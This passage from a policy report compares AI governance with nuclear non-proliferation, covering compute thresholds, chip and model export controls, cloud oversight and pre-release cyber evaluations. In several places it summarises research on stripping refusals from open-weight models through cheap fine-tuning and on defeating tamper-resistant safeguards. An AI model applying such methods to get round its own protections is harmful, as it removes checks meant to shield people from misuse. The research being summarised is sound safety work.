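One objection to the comparison is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's most important use in world politics is the bomb. AI is a general-purpose technology, and its most common uses will probably be commercial. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that no particular mode of operation separates a harmful AI system from a peaceful one. The same model that helps scientists make a new drug could help a terrorist make a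 neurotoxin.

This breadth also makes inspection harder, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Governments could accept nuclear inspectors partly because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors of AI models would probably need to see the models' algorithms, training data and planned uses, which could expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe also think civilian AI could be ready for military use within hours, so inspectors would have trouble keeping up.

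Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no input as easy to withhold as fissile material. Computing power comes closest, since a few companies dominate the production of advanced chips. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of chips to China, other manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the computing power a developer needs.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment also argues, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), that it is harder to set a limit for compute than for nuclear material. The IAEA can state roughly how much uranium or plutonium is enough for a weapon, because the answer depends mostly on physics. Nobody can give a similar figure for compute, because a model's danger also depends on its data, design and training. Even a government with complete control over chips would have to guess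 where to set the limit.

Finally, Horowitz and Kahn object that the strategic value of AI rises gradually. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs. They allow that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they consider this unproven.

Governments may also never come to share a sense of danger about a technology that arrives gradually. The whole world learned at once from the bombing of Hiroshima that atomic weapons existed. Panda suspects that AI may have no such moment and may spread more like electricity and aviation. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, compares the danger from AI more to nuclear winter than to nuclear war. The harm would then come through a chain of uncertain consequences,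 which governments could dispute for years.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. They would rather model AI policy on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which oversee products in wide use.

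Product regulation may work well for companies that sell AI services, but a product regulator, like the IAEA, could not reach a person who runs published weights in private. An aviation regulator knows which companies build airliners and can ground an unsafe model. An AI regulator would have much less control over weights that anyone can download and alter at home.

### Private companies and public release

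Some American officials have treated AI as a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks such comparisons are misdirecting policy. She wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with racing to develop it.

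Several participants at a February 2026 meeting of the Federation of American Scientists said the label also obscures the fact that the US government is not the main builder of these systems. The government therefore can't manage them through central secrecy or direct control, as it did with the bomb. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two.

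Gibbons does find the comparison helpful in one respect, which is that a great deal depends on one person's judgement in both cases. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a leading AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people, although the harm from AI would come later and through other people's misuse.

More oversight of company heads might prevent some reckless releases. It would do less to stop a capability from spreading, because if one company holds back a model, someone else may publish an equivalent within months. By contrast, a president who decides against a nuclear launch prevents that attack completely.

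*The Trouble With the Nuclear AI Analogy*, a *Foreign Affairs* article that Gibbons also quotes, says nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog" to publicly releasing a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. The nearest precedent is probably the supply of civilian nuclear technology, such as the Canadian reactor that produced plutonium for India's 1974 test. But Canada supplied that reactor to one known government, which still had to separate the plutonium and build a device.

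### What nuclear latency answers

Most of these objections are to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. They are weaker against a comparison with nuclear latency, which is also gradual, has peaceful uses and exists in many more countries than the weapons do.

Klyman and Piliero see a clear line between peaceful and military nuclear work. They say that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but Japan has built a civilian industry around it, and the NPT allows this under inspection. Governments have therefore had to accept facilities that could serve either purpose, and to judge them by how their owners behave. AI is more general than nuclear technology, but the nuclear case does show that governments can have some control over a dual-use technology without a clear line between its uses.

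The gradual increase in AI's value is also less of a problem for this comparison, because latent nuclear capability can grow gradually too. Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to about a week without Iran crossing a line that everyone recognised as the start of a weapons programme. Other governments had to decide how much capability was too much, as they now do with AI.

A technology that improves gradually can still become dangerous at a particular point. Horowitz and Kahn are right that states competing for advantage will gain from each improvement, but someone trying to prevent a particular kind of attack has more reason to worry about the first model that makes it possible.

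The two sides disagree less about scarce inputs than they seem to. Nuclear export controls mainly gained time and never put the technology entirely out of reach. Horowitz and Kahn likewise write in AI Frontiers that export controls can give a country "a window of time" before its competitors catch up. They object to the hope that controls can stop the spread for good, and the history of nuclear latency doesn't support that hope either.

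### What it leaves unanswered

Even latent nuclear capability differs from advanced AI in some ways. The most important difference is that copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. A. Q. Khan could copy centrifuge designs, but Pakistan still had to make the centrifuges, run them for years and find uranium to feed them. Someone who receives a model can share it again the same day. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats the speed of this spread as the key difference between the two technologies.

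The people who hold a model's weights may also be private or anonymous, and nobody has a full list of those who have downloaded an open-weight model. By contrast, analysts can list the states with enrichment or reprocessing plants, and each has a government that others can threaten, reassure or bargain with.

Restraint also achieves less when many people hold the capability. About two-thirds of latent nuclear states never built a bomb, which is widely considered a success. Suppose a million people download a model and only one in 100,000 wants to use it for a serious attack. That still leaves ten would-be attackers, as many as the states that have ever built nuclear weapons. Each could probably do far less damage than a nuclear-armed state, but there would be no practical way to find and dissuade all ten in advance.

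Finally, no act in AI corresponds to assembling a weapon. A latent state must still take several slow steps to build a bomb, and each gives other governments a chance to notice and its own leaders a chance to reconsider. Someone with a capable model can go from ordinary work to an attack by typing a different request. Fine-tuning the model first to remove its refusals would not stand out, because people also fine-tune models for harmless reasons.

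An attacker may still leave traces by renting many chips, buying laboratory supplies or probing a company's network. But these are signs of a particular attack, and they may appear only days or hours before it, which is far less warning than the months governments usually had with fissile material.

### Four questions for any safety lever

These differences suggest four questions to ask about any measure meant to reduce the danger from AI. The questions are a working test devised for this report, not an established method.

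1. What scarce or visible thing does the lever act on?
2. Does that thing remain scarce or visible once a model's weights are public?
3. Whose cooperation does the lever need?
4. How long does it last?

Controls work by restricting something scarce, and model weights stop being scarce when a developer publishes them. Controls also depend on cooperation, so a measure that works on a few large companies may have no effect on an unknown person with a copy. Temporary measures can still be useful. South Korea and Brazil both ended their nuclear efforts during delays that would not have lasted forever.

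IAEA safeguards are a useful test case because their record is long and mixed. They cover uranium and plutonium, which are scarce, and the plants that produce them, which are hard to hide.

The nuclear equivalent of publishing a model's weights is the spread of knowledge about how to make a bomb. Safeguards still work well when that knowledge spreads. According to Panda, scientists on the Manhattan Project understood before the first test in 1945 that no single secret could prevent other countries from building a bomb. Control therefore came to depend on the nuclear material. Libya bought centrifuge technology from Khan's network but never produced a weapon. Safeguards would fail only if states could copy enriched uranium as easily as a design.

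Safeguards are most fragile in their reliance on cooperation, because inspectors can go only where a government lets them. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that Iran's earlier commitment to inspection made its nuclear work harder to hide. That helped, but it didn't stop Iran from barring inspectors from the bombed sites in 2025.

Governments may be even less willing to accept inspections of AI. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Baker expects them to resist burdensome checks because they give AI security a fairly low priority, although this could change as the risks become more pressing. They would also need their own companies to cooperate before they could promise much to anyone else. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

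Nuclear safeguards have lasted for decades in most countries, but a government can end them on three months' notice, or sooner by keeping inspectors out. Inspectors' findings also go out of date, as the IAEA's figure for Iran's enriched uranium has since June 2025.

Nuclear safeguards are strongest at accounting for material, but an agency could not account for AI models in the same way. It could count the copies on a company's own computers, but once a model was published, it would not know how many other copies existed or who had them. Counting chips would be more likely to work, because each chip is a physical object that only one owner can use at a time. According to Hatz, Baker argues that checks on AI could become about as manageable as nuclear ones if they focus on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance.

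## Do compute thresholds and chip controls survive the spread?

Training a frontier model takes so much compute that only a few companies can do it. Compute thresholds and chip controls rely on this, and both still affect those companies. They do little about someone who has already downloaded a model's weights, and a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models as the compute needed to train them falls.

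### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the lowest threshold of the main laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to start enforcing them a year later. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

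California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Every developer above it must publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

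New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments signed in March brought it close to California's law. They removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit and the ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act requires large developers to register with a state regulator and disclose how they handle risks. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

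A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also start at 10²⁶ FLOP and add duties as developers get bigger. Large developers would have to pass a yearly audit, and very large ones hire a licensed outside body to assess whether they were reducing catastrophic risks enough. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

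| Law | Training compute | Size test for the heavier duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million a year | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million a year | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | In three years, revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Bill |
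| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | In three years, revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Bill |

Congress may override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Members of both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after its referral to committee that day. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have a separate draft, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws.

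### Fine-tuning, distillation and open weights

California, New York and the federal bill all add the compute used for later fine-tuning to the original total. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cross the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold after slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP of further training. This covers developers who keep building on an old model, but the cheap changes that matter most for misuse add almost nothing to the total. Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from a Llama model with less than $200 of compute.

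Responsibility is less clear when one company alters another's frontier model. The law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain one to check whether New York's law covers them. The EU's rule is more definite. Under guidance from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a large model will use close to that much.

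According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of the law covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, however few operations the training took. The March amendments dropped this rule, and the law now counts only the compute used to train and modify the model itself. A student model can therefore stay well below 10²⁶ FLOP while gaining much of the ability of a teacher trained with far more than that.

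The original rule would have been hard to enforce. A regulator would have had to show where the student's training data came from, and a developer who had copied a rival's model through hundreds of accounts would have had good reason to hide the source. But the rule would have covered companies that distilled openly, including from their own larger models. The EU's law partly accounts for distillation, because it counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. That may include the compute used to produce the teacher's answers, which is usually tiny compared with the compute used to train the teacher.

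These thresholds still apply to developers that publish their models' weights. The EU excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose a systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights among the changes that could require a new report on a model's risks before the change is made. That is the right time for a report, because the developer can still decide not to publish.

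After a model's weights are published, the law still binds the developer but barely constrains anyone else. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host, use or build on other people's models do not count as frontier developers in New York. A hosting company may be the only business able to see what a customer is doing with an open-weight model, but New York's law does not require it to look. Likewise, suspension orders under the FRONTIER Act would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

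Federal policy has tended to leave open-weight models alone. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes their exclusion from the government's risk review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group. The article credits open-weight models with promoting competition but argues that the review should cover them.

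### How a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose that training a model with a certain capability takes *C* FLOP today, and that the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it takes *C*/*r*ᵗ. The capability drops below a threshold *T* after

*t* = log(*C*/*T*) / log(*r*).

If training a model with a given capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP now and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will drop below 10²⁵ FLOP in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). A new model with that capability, which would be at California's threshold today, could then fall below both California's threshold and the EU's.

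Threefold a year is close to the measured rates. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about 2.2 years. Their range of five to 14 months per halving gives 1.4 to 3.9 years, so the estimate is rough.

Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 gives a similar result. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and used less than a sixth of the compute, so the compute needed fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ in less than 2.3 years. This is only one pair of models, and Epoch had to estimate GPT-4's compute because OpenAI never published it. But DeepSeek-V3 is the better model, and it is still well below the EU's threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

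Compute thresholds erode more slowly than open-weight models spread, since these trail closed models by only about two to seven months. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer who matches a 10²⁶ FLOP model six months later still needs about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, unless it also relies on distillation. That is far above the EU's threshold but below the American ones. If the original model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the follower would need 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above all of these thresholds.

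A near-frontier open-weight model may therefore still be above a legal threshold when it is released, but the more immediate problem is that its developer may be in another country. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and an American regulator would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in the country. The erosion of thresholds matters more over two or three years, when much smaller developers can afford to train equally capable models.

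### Compute at run time

All of these thresholds count the compute used to build a model, but users can also improve its results by using more compute on each answer. They can let it reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. A model below the threshold may then perform as well as a larger one that answers quickly.

Reasoning takes very little compute compared with training. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses about two operations per weight for each token (a short piece of text). A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token would therefore need about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to write a million tokens of reasoning. That is one 50-millionth of the EU's threshold, yet it could let the model complete a hard task it would otherwise fail.

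Lawmakers could not fix this by adding run-time compute to the total. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day for recipes and homework help, the same model would pass 10²⁵ operations in 50 days. Total use measures how popular a model is. To find out what a model can do with more run-time compute per task, someone has to test it under those conditions.

### The case for keeping thresholds

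Developers can apply a compute threshold before training begins, when there is no model to test yet, because they have to plan how many chips they will use and for how long. A regulator can also check the amount of compute fairly easily against records of hardware and electricity. Thresholds also spare small developers from rules meant for the largest ones.

A compute threshold works best as a first filter for new models. Pilz and colleagues expect the developers who spend the most to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. If they are right, a threshold covers the first company to reach a capability, though it misses many that reach it later. The regulator would get its warning before other companies catch up, when it is most useful.

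Governments can update a threshold, but some laws make this easier than others. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure as algorithms and hardware improve. It can also classify a model that falls below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of business users, and could use this power for a model like DeepSeek-V3.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. Raising the threshold makes sense if ordinary, low-risk models start to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. But the official would also have to consider better algorithms, which make models below the threshold more dangerous. Only Congress could lower the threshold in response, by passing another law.

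Lowering the threshold would also impose the duties on many more developers. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a government would have to cut the threshold from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ within two years to keep covering that capability. Most of the newly covered developers' models would be well behind the frontier, and anyone could already download models that matched them.

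Lawmakers can combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's revenue, as California and New York do. This helps direct the heaviest duties at companies able to carry them out, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and publish it before earning $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's test also includes spending, but a developer would still need more than $50 million in revenue to count as large.

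An American export rule from January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but exempted any that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule. The exemption was still sensible because it would have ended controls on a model once people could download a better one, though it would not have reduced the danger from the better model.

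Under the four-question test, a compute threshold relies on something regulators can still see in new training runs but not in copies of a finished model. It requires the cooperation of perhaps ten companies in two countries, although American law has limited reach over the Chinese ones. For any particular capability, the threshold works for about two years per tenfold fall in the compute required. It works longer for identifying the largest new models, as long as developers still need large training runs to advance the frontier.

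### Chips and fissile material

Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. A government that can influence these three companies can affect almost every large AI developer. The United States has used this influence since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

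The comparison with plutonium is weaker once the chips leave the factory. Governments keep plutonium under guard and report it to inspectors by the gram, but companies sell AI chips by the million to ordinary businesses, which can resell them. A chip also loses much of its value within a few years as better ones appear, whereas plutonium from the 1970s could still go into a bomb. This helps the country imposing the controls, because a buyer who relies on smuggled chips has to keep smuggling newer ones.

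Compute has no equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium, but we can roughly estimate how many chips a developer needs. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, or 3,200 to reach 10²⁵. Running one copy of a model with a trillion weights takes only about 16 H100s, enough to hold it in memory.

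This difference largely determines what chip controls can do. A chip shortage can prevent a developer from training a frontier model or running thousands of copies of one, but it can hardly keep a determined group from getting the 16 chips it needs to run a single copy.

#### Current rules and leaks

American chip controls are difficult to judge as a whole because China has faced a different set of limits almost every year. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider some sales to China case by case, including sales of Nvidia's H200, which it had previously expected to refuse. The Compute Law Blog reports that the rules also cover foreign-made chips that use American technology, that they are revised often, and that some provisions are on hold.

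CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In a single data centre, 140,000 chips of the H100's class could complete four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. But the smuggled chips went to many buyers, who may have used them for much smaller jobs. The range of the estimate is also far wider than the IAEA would accept in a country's plutonium accounts.

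Chinese companies also get around the restrictions legally by renting the chips abroad. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes how companies linked to American adversaries have used restricted chips through cloud services. The chip stays where the law allows it, and the customer sends work to it over the internet. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would restrict such access.

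Chinese chip production is the longer-term problem. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that Chinese companies could eventually match the skills of today's leading suppliers, and that export controls give them more reason to try. A ban guarantees customers for local chips that would otherwise lose to Nvidia's. Uranium suppliers faced a milder version of this problem, because few countries wanted an enrichment industry for commercial reasons alone.

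#### Have the controls worked?

Some supporters of chip controls expect them only to slow China's AI progress. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argued that good controls delay and weaken China's ability to train and run frontier AI (FDD 2025). The controls would have to cover chips, advanced memory and the networks that link chips. The United States could use the extra time to expand production with its allies and deploy its own AI.

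Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that chip controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources but notes that DeepSeek still released highly competitive models. It argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting with more efficient methods. A July 2026 Lawfare article went further and called it a fallacy that denying rivals access to AI keeps the United States ahead.

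Both sides have some evidence. China seems to be short of chips, since the United States has received about seven times as much new AI computing capacity as China since 2022. But that advantage has given the United States an average lead of only about seven months. Nobody knows how small that lead would have been without the controls, and some of the hardware gap would exist anyway because American companies have spent so much.

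Horowitz and Kahn argued in AI Frontiers that if freely available open-weight models are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, governments will have less reason to stockpile restricted chips. The controls would then affect only the few projects that need the best models. But the growing use of run-time compute makes chips matter more, because running a weaker model for longer on each problem takes more hardware. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

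### Export controls on the models

In 2026 the American government tried to control the models directly. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The order lasted nearly three weeks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the government lifted it after Anthropic agreed to additional protections, and argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. The availability of alternatives may partly explain the decision, but the government also got the additional protections in return, and the burden on Anthropic's American customers would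 have been a problem even without alternatives.

The episode shows how much power a government has over a closed model. One letter to one company cut off every user in the world. No nuclear supplier has ever been able to do that to its customers after delivery. But the order's legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. It adds that if remote access to a model counts as an export, the same reasoning could apply to many other companies that offer AI through the cloud.

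No such letter could have withdrawn an open-weight model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the June order. He argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. This claim is narrower than those either side usually makes in the debate over chips. The remaining question is what the model's users and its developer's competitors still have to get from someone else.

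Developers who rely on distillation have to keep getting answers from stronger, closed models, so a government could require the owners of those models to refuse certain foreign companies. In July 2026 the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). American exporters need a licence to supply companies on that list. A listing could slow a developer's next model by cutting off chips and perhaps access to American AI services. It wouldn't remove the models the company had already published, or by itself stop Americans from downloading them.

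Governments could also control whether models are published, but for the best open-weight models that decision is mostly China's. Uren reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Going by the releases of late 2026, the lag would roughly double if China stopped its companies from publishing their best models. That would probably slow the spread more than anything Washington could do alone. But China would have its own reasons for such a ban and might drop it as soon as they changed.

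American law does less to restrict the publication of model weights. US export rules generally don't apply to published technology, and the January 2025 rule explicitly exempted open weights. Even if Congress changed this, a ban on publication by American companies wouldn't cover Chinese models, which are the most capable open-weight models.

### What cloud providers can see

Most organisations that want to run a large model rent the hardware. Cloud providers and data centres therefore remain a point of control after a model's weights are public, because they know who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. They can refuse a customer or report a suspicious one. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

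Such checks suit large operations. A customer who rents 3,200 chips for three months is spending millions of dollars and can't easily remain anonymous. Someone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model, perhaps to attack many companies at once, also needs either a lot of hardware in one place or many separate accounts. The provider may not know what the chips are doing, especially if the customer encrypts its work, but it can ask who the customer is.

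The checks are much weaker against small operations. At AISI's estimated prices, a thousand long simulated attacks would cost about $46,000 with GLM-5.2 and $1,200 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Many legitimate small businesses spend that much on computing every month. A provider that investigated every customer of this size would annoy nearly all of them and still have little idea what to look for.

Attackers can also choose a provider that doesn't check its customers. Under the four-question test, this is the main weakness of customer checks. Controlling chips has an advantage over controlling weights, because chips stay scarce after a model's weights are public. But the checks need cooperation from hosting companies in every country with a large supply of chips. The United States has most of the world's new capacity and could cover much of the market alone, though the companies it missed would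 still have far more than the 16 or so chips needed to run one copy of a large model.

People who own their hardware avoid the checks. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models are already small enough to run on a personal device. These are weaker than the largest open-weight models, but according to Epoch AI's figures, models that run on home computers are no more than a year behind the frontier. A cloud provider may therefore be able to detect small-scale misuse of a particular capability for only about a year before home computers can run models that have it. Running thousands of copies will still require a data centre after that.

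## Do evaluations survive the spread?

The amount of compute behind a model gives a regulator only a rough idea of what the model can do. An evaluation measures its abilities directly. Testers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record how far it gets.

Governments and companies use evaluations for two purposes. The first is to decide before release whether a model should go out and with what protections. This works only if the developer waits for the result and acts on it. The second is to inform governments about what a model already in circulation can do. This requires only access to the model, which is easy to get once anyone can download it.

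### Tests before release

OpenAI put its Astra models through such a gate in 2026. Under the company's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. That summer OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and it delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

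The company then trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks. OpenAI reported that, in tests that tried to get round its protections, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, it can also monitor accounts and apply stricter rules to risky ones.

The American government can also review models before release. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that President Trump signed an order on 3 June requiring a framework for testing them. Companies can choose whether to submit closed models for review. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the White House decided not to publish the framework, and that in October outsiders still did not know exactly which models it covered. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and the government does have some power to delay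 a release. In June the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a broad launch of GPT-5.6, and the company planned to release it in stages instead, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

This kind of pressure works on companies that want the government's goodwill. It has little effect on a Chinese developer, and the framework leaves out open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers published their results on 23 July, but they had no power to stop the release, and Moonshot went ahead. Even testers with that power might have allowed the release, since Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best closed models.

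Developers can also use a gate on an open-weight model only once, before release. If testers find a dangerous ability after release, the owner of a closed model can add a filter or shut the model down, as Anthropic did in June. The publisher of an open-weight model can only warn people.

### Removing a model's protections

Testing an open-weight model with its protections on reveals little about what an attacker could do with it. Hedlin writes that users can often remove these protections easily, and Lermen and colleagues removed them cheaply by fine-tuning. The dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, so fine-tuning only has to stop the model from refusing.

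Researchers have tried to make protections harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the weights to withstand them. The protections survived hundreds of steps of later fine-tuning. But in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to the attack could defeat such defences, and that their durability was easy to overestimate.

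Another approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the training data of several small models. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, and their other abilities did not suffer. They could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool.

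Filtering is therefore more promising than trained refusals, at least for specialised knowledge that a model does not need for anything else. It would probably work less well for hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws already has most of the skills needed to exploit them. Filtering also depends on the developer's cooperation. Hedlin wants the United States to develop better methods and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Until developers adopt something that works, a government should assume that anyone who downloads a model can use all its abilities.

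### What governments learned about Kimi K3

The British and American institutes' results on Kimi K3 could not stop its release, but they were useful as intelligence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that was best at hacking in June, and with the leading American closed models.

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how well a model can turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target, for any of the flaws. The most capable models achieved it for 20 on average.

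The institutes also tested the models on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had used to measure GLM-5.2's lag. On average GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

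The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and the designers had planted a route through the network. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

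The evaluators switched off the American models' outer protections to measure the models' full capabilities. Kimi K3's protections did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so an attacker might not need to fine-tune it first.

### The Zero Energy test

By December AISI had a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route, so a model has to find its own way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

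AISI tried three OpenAI models on it.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
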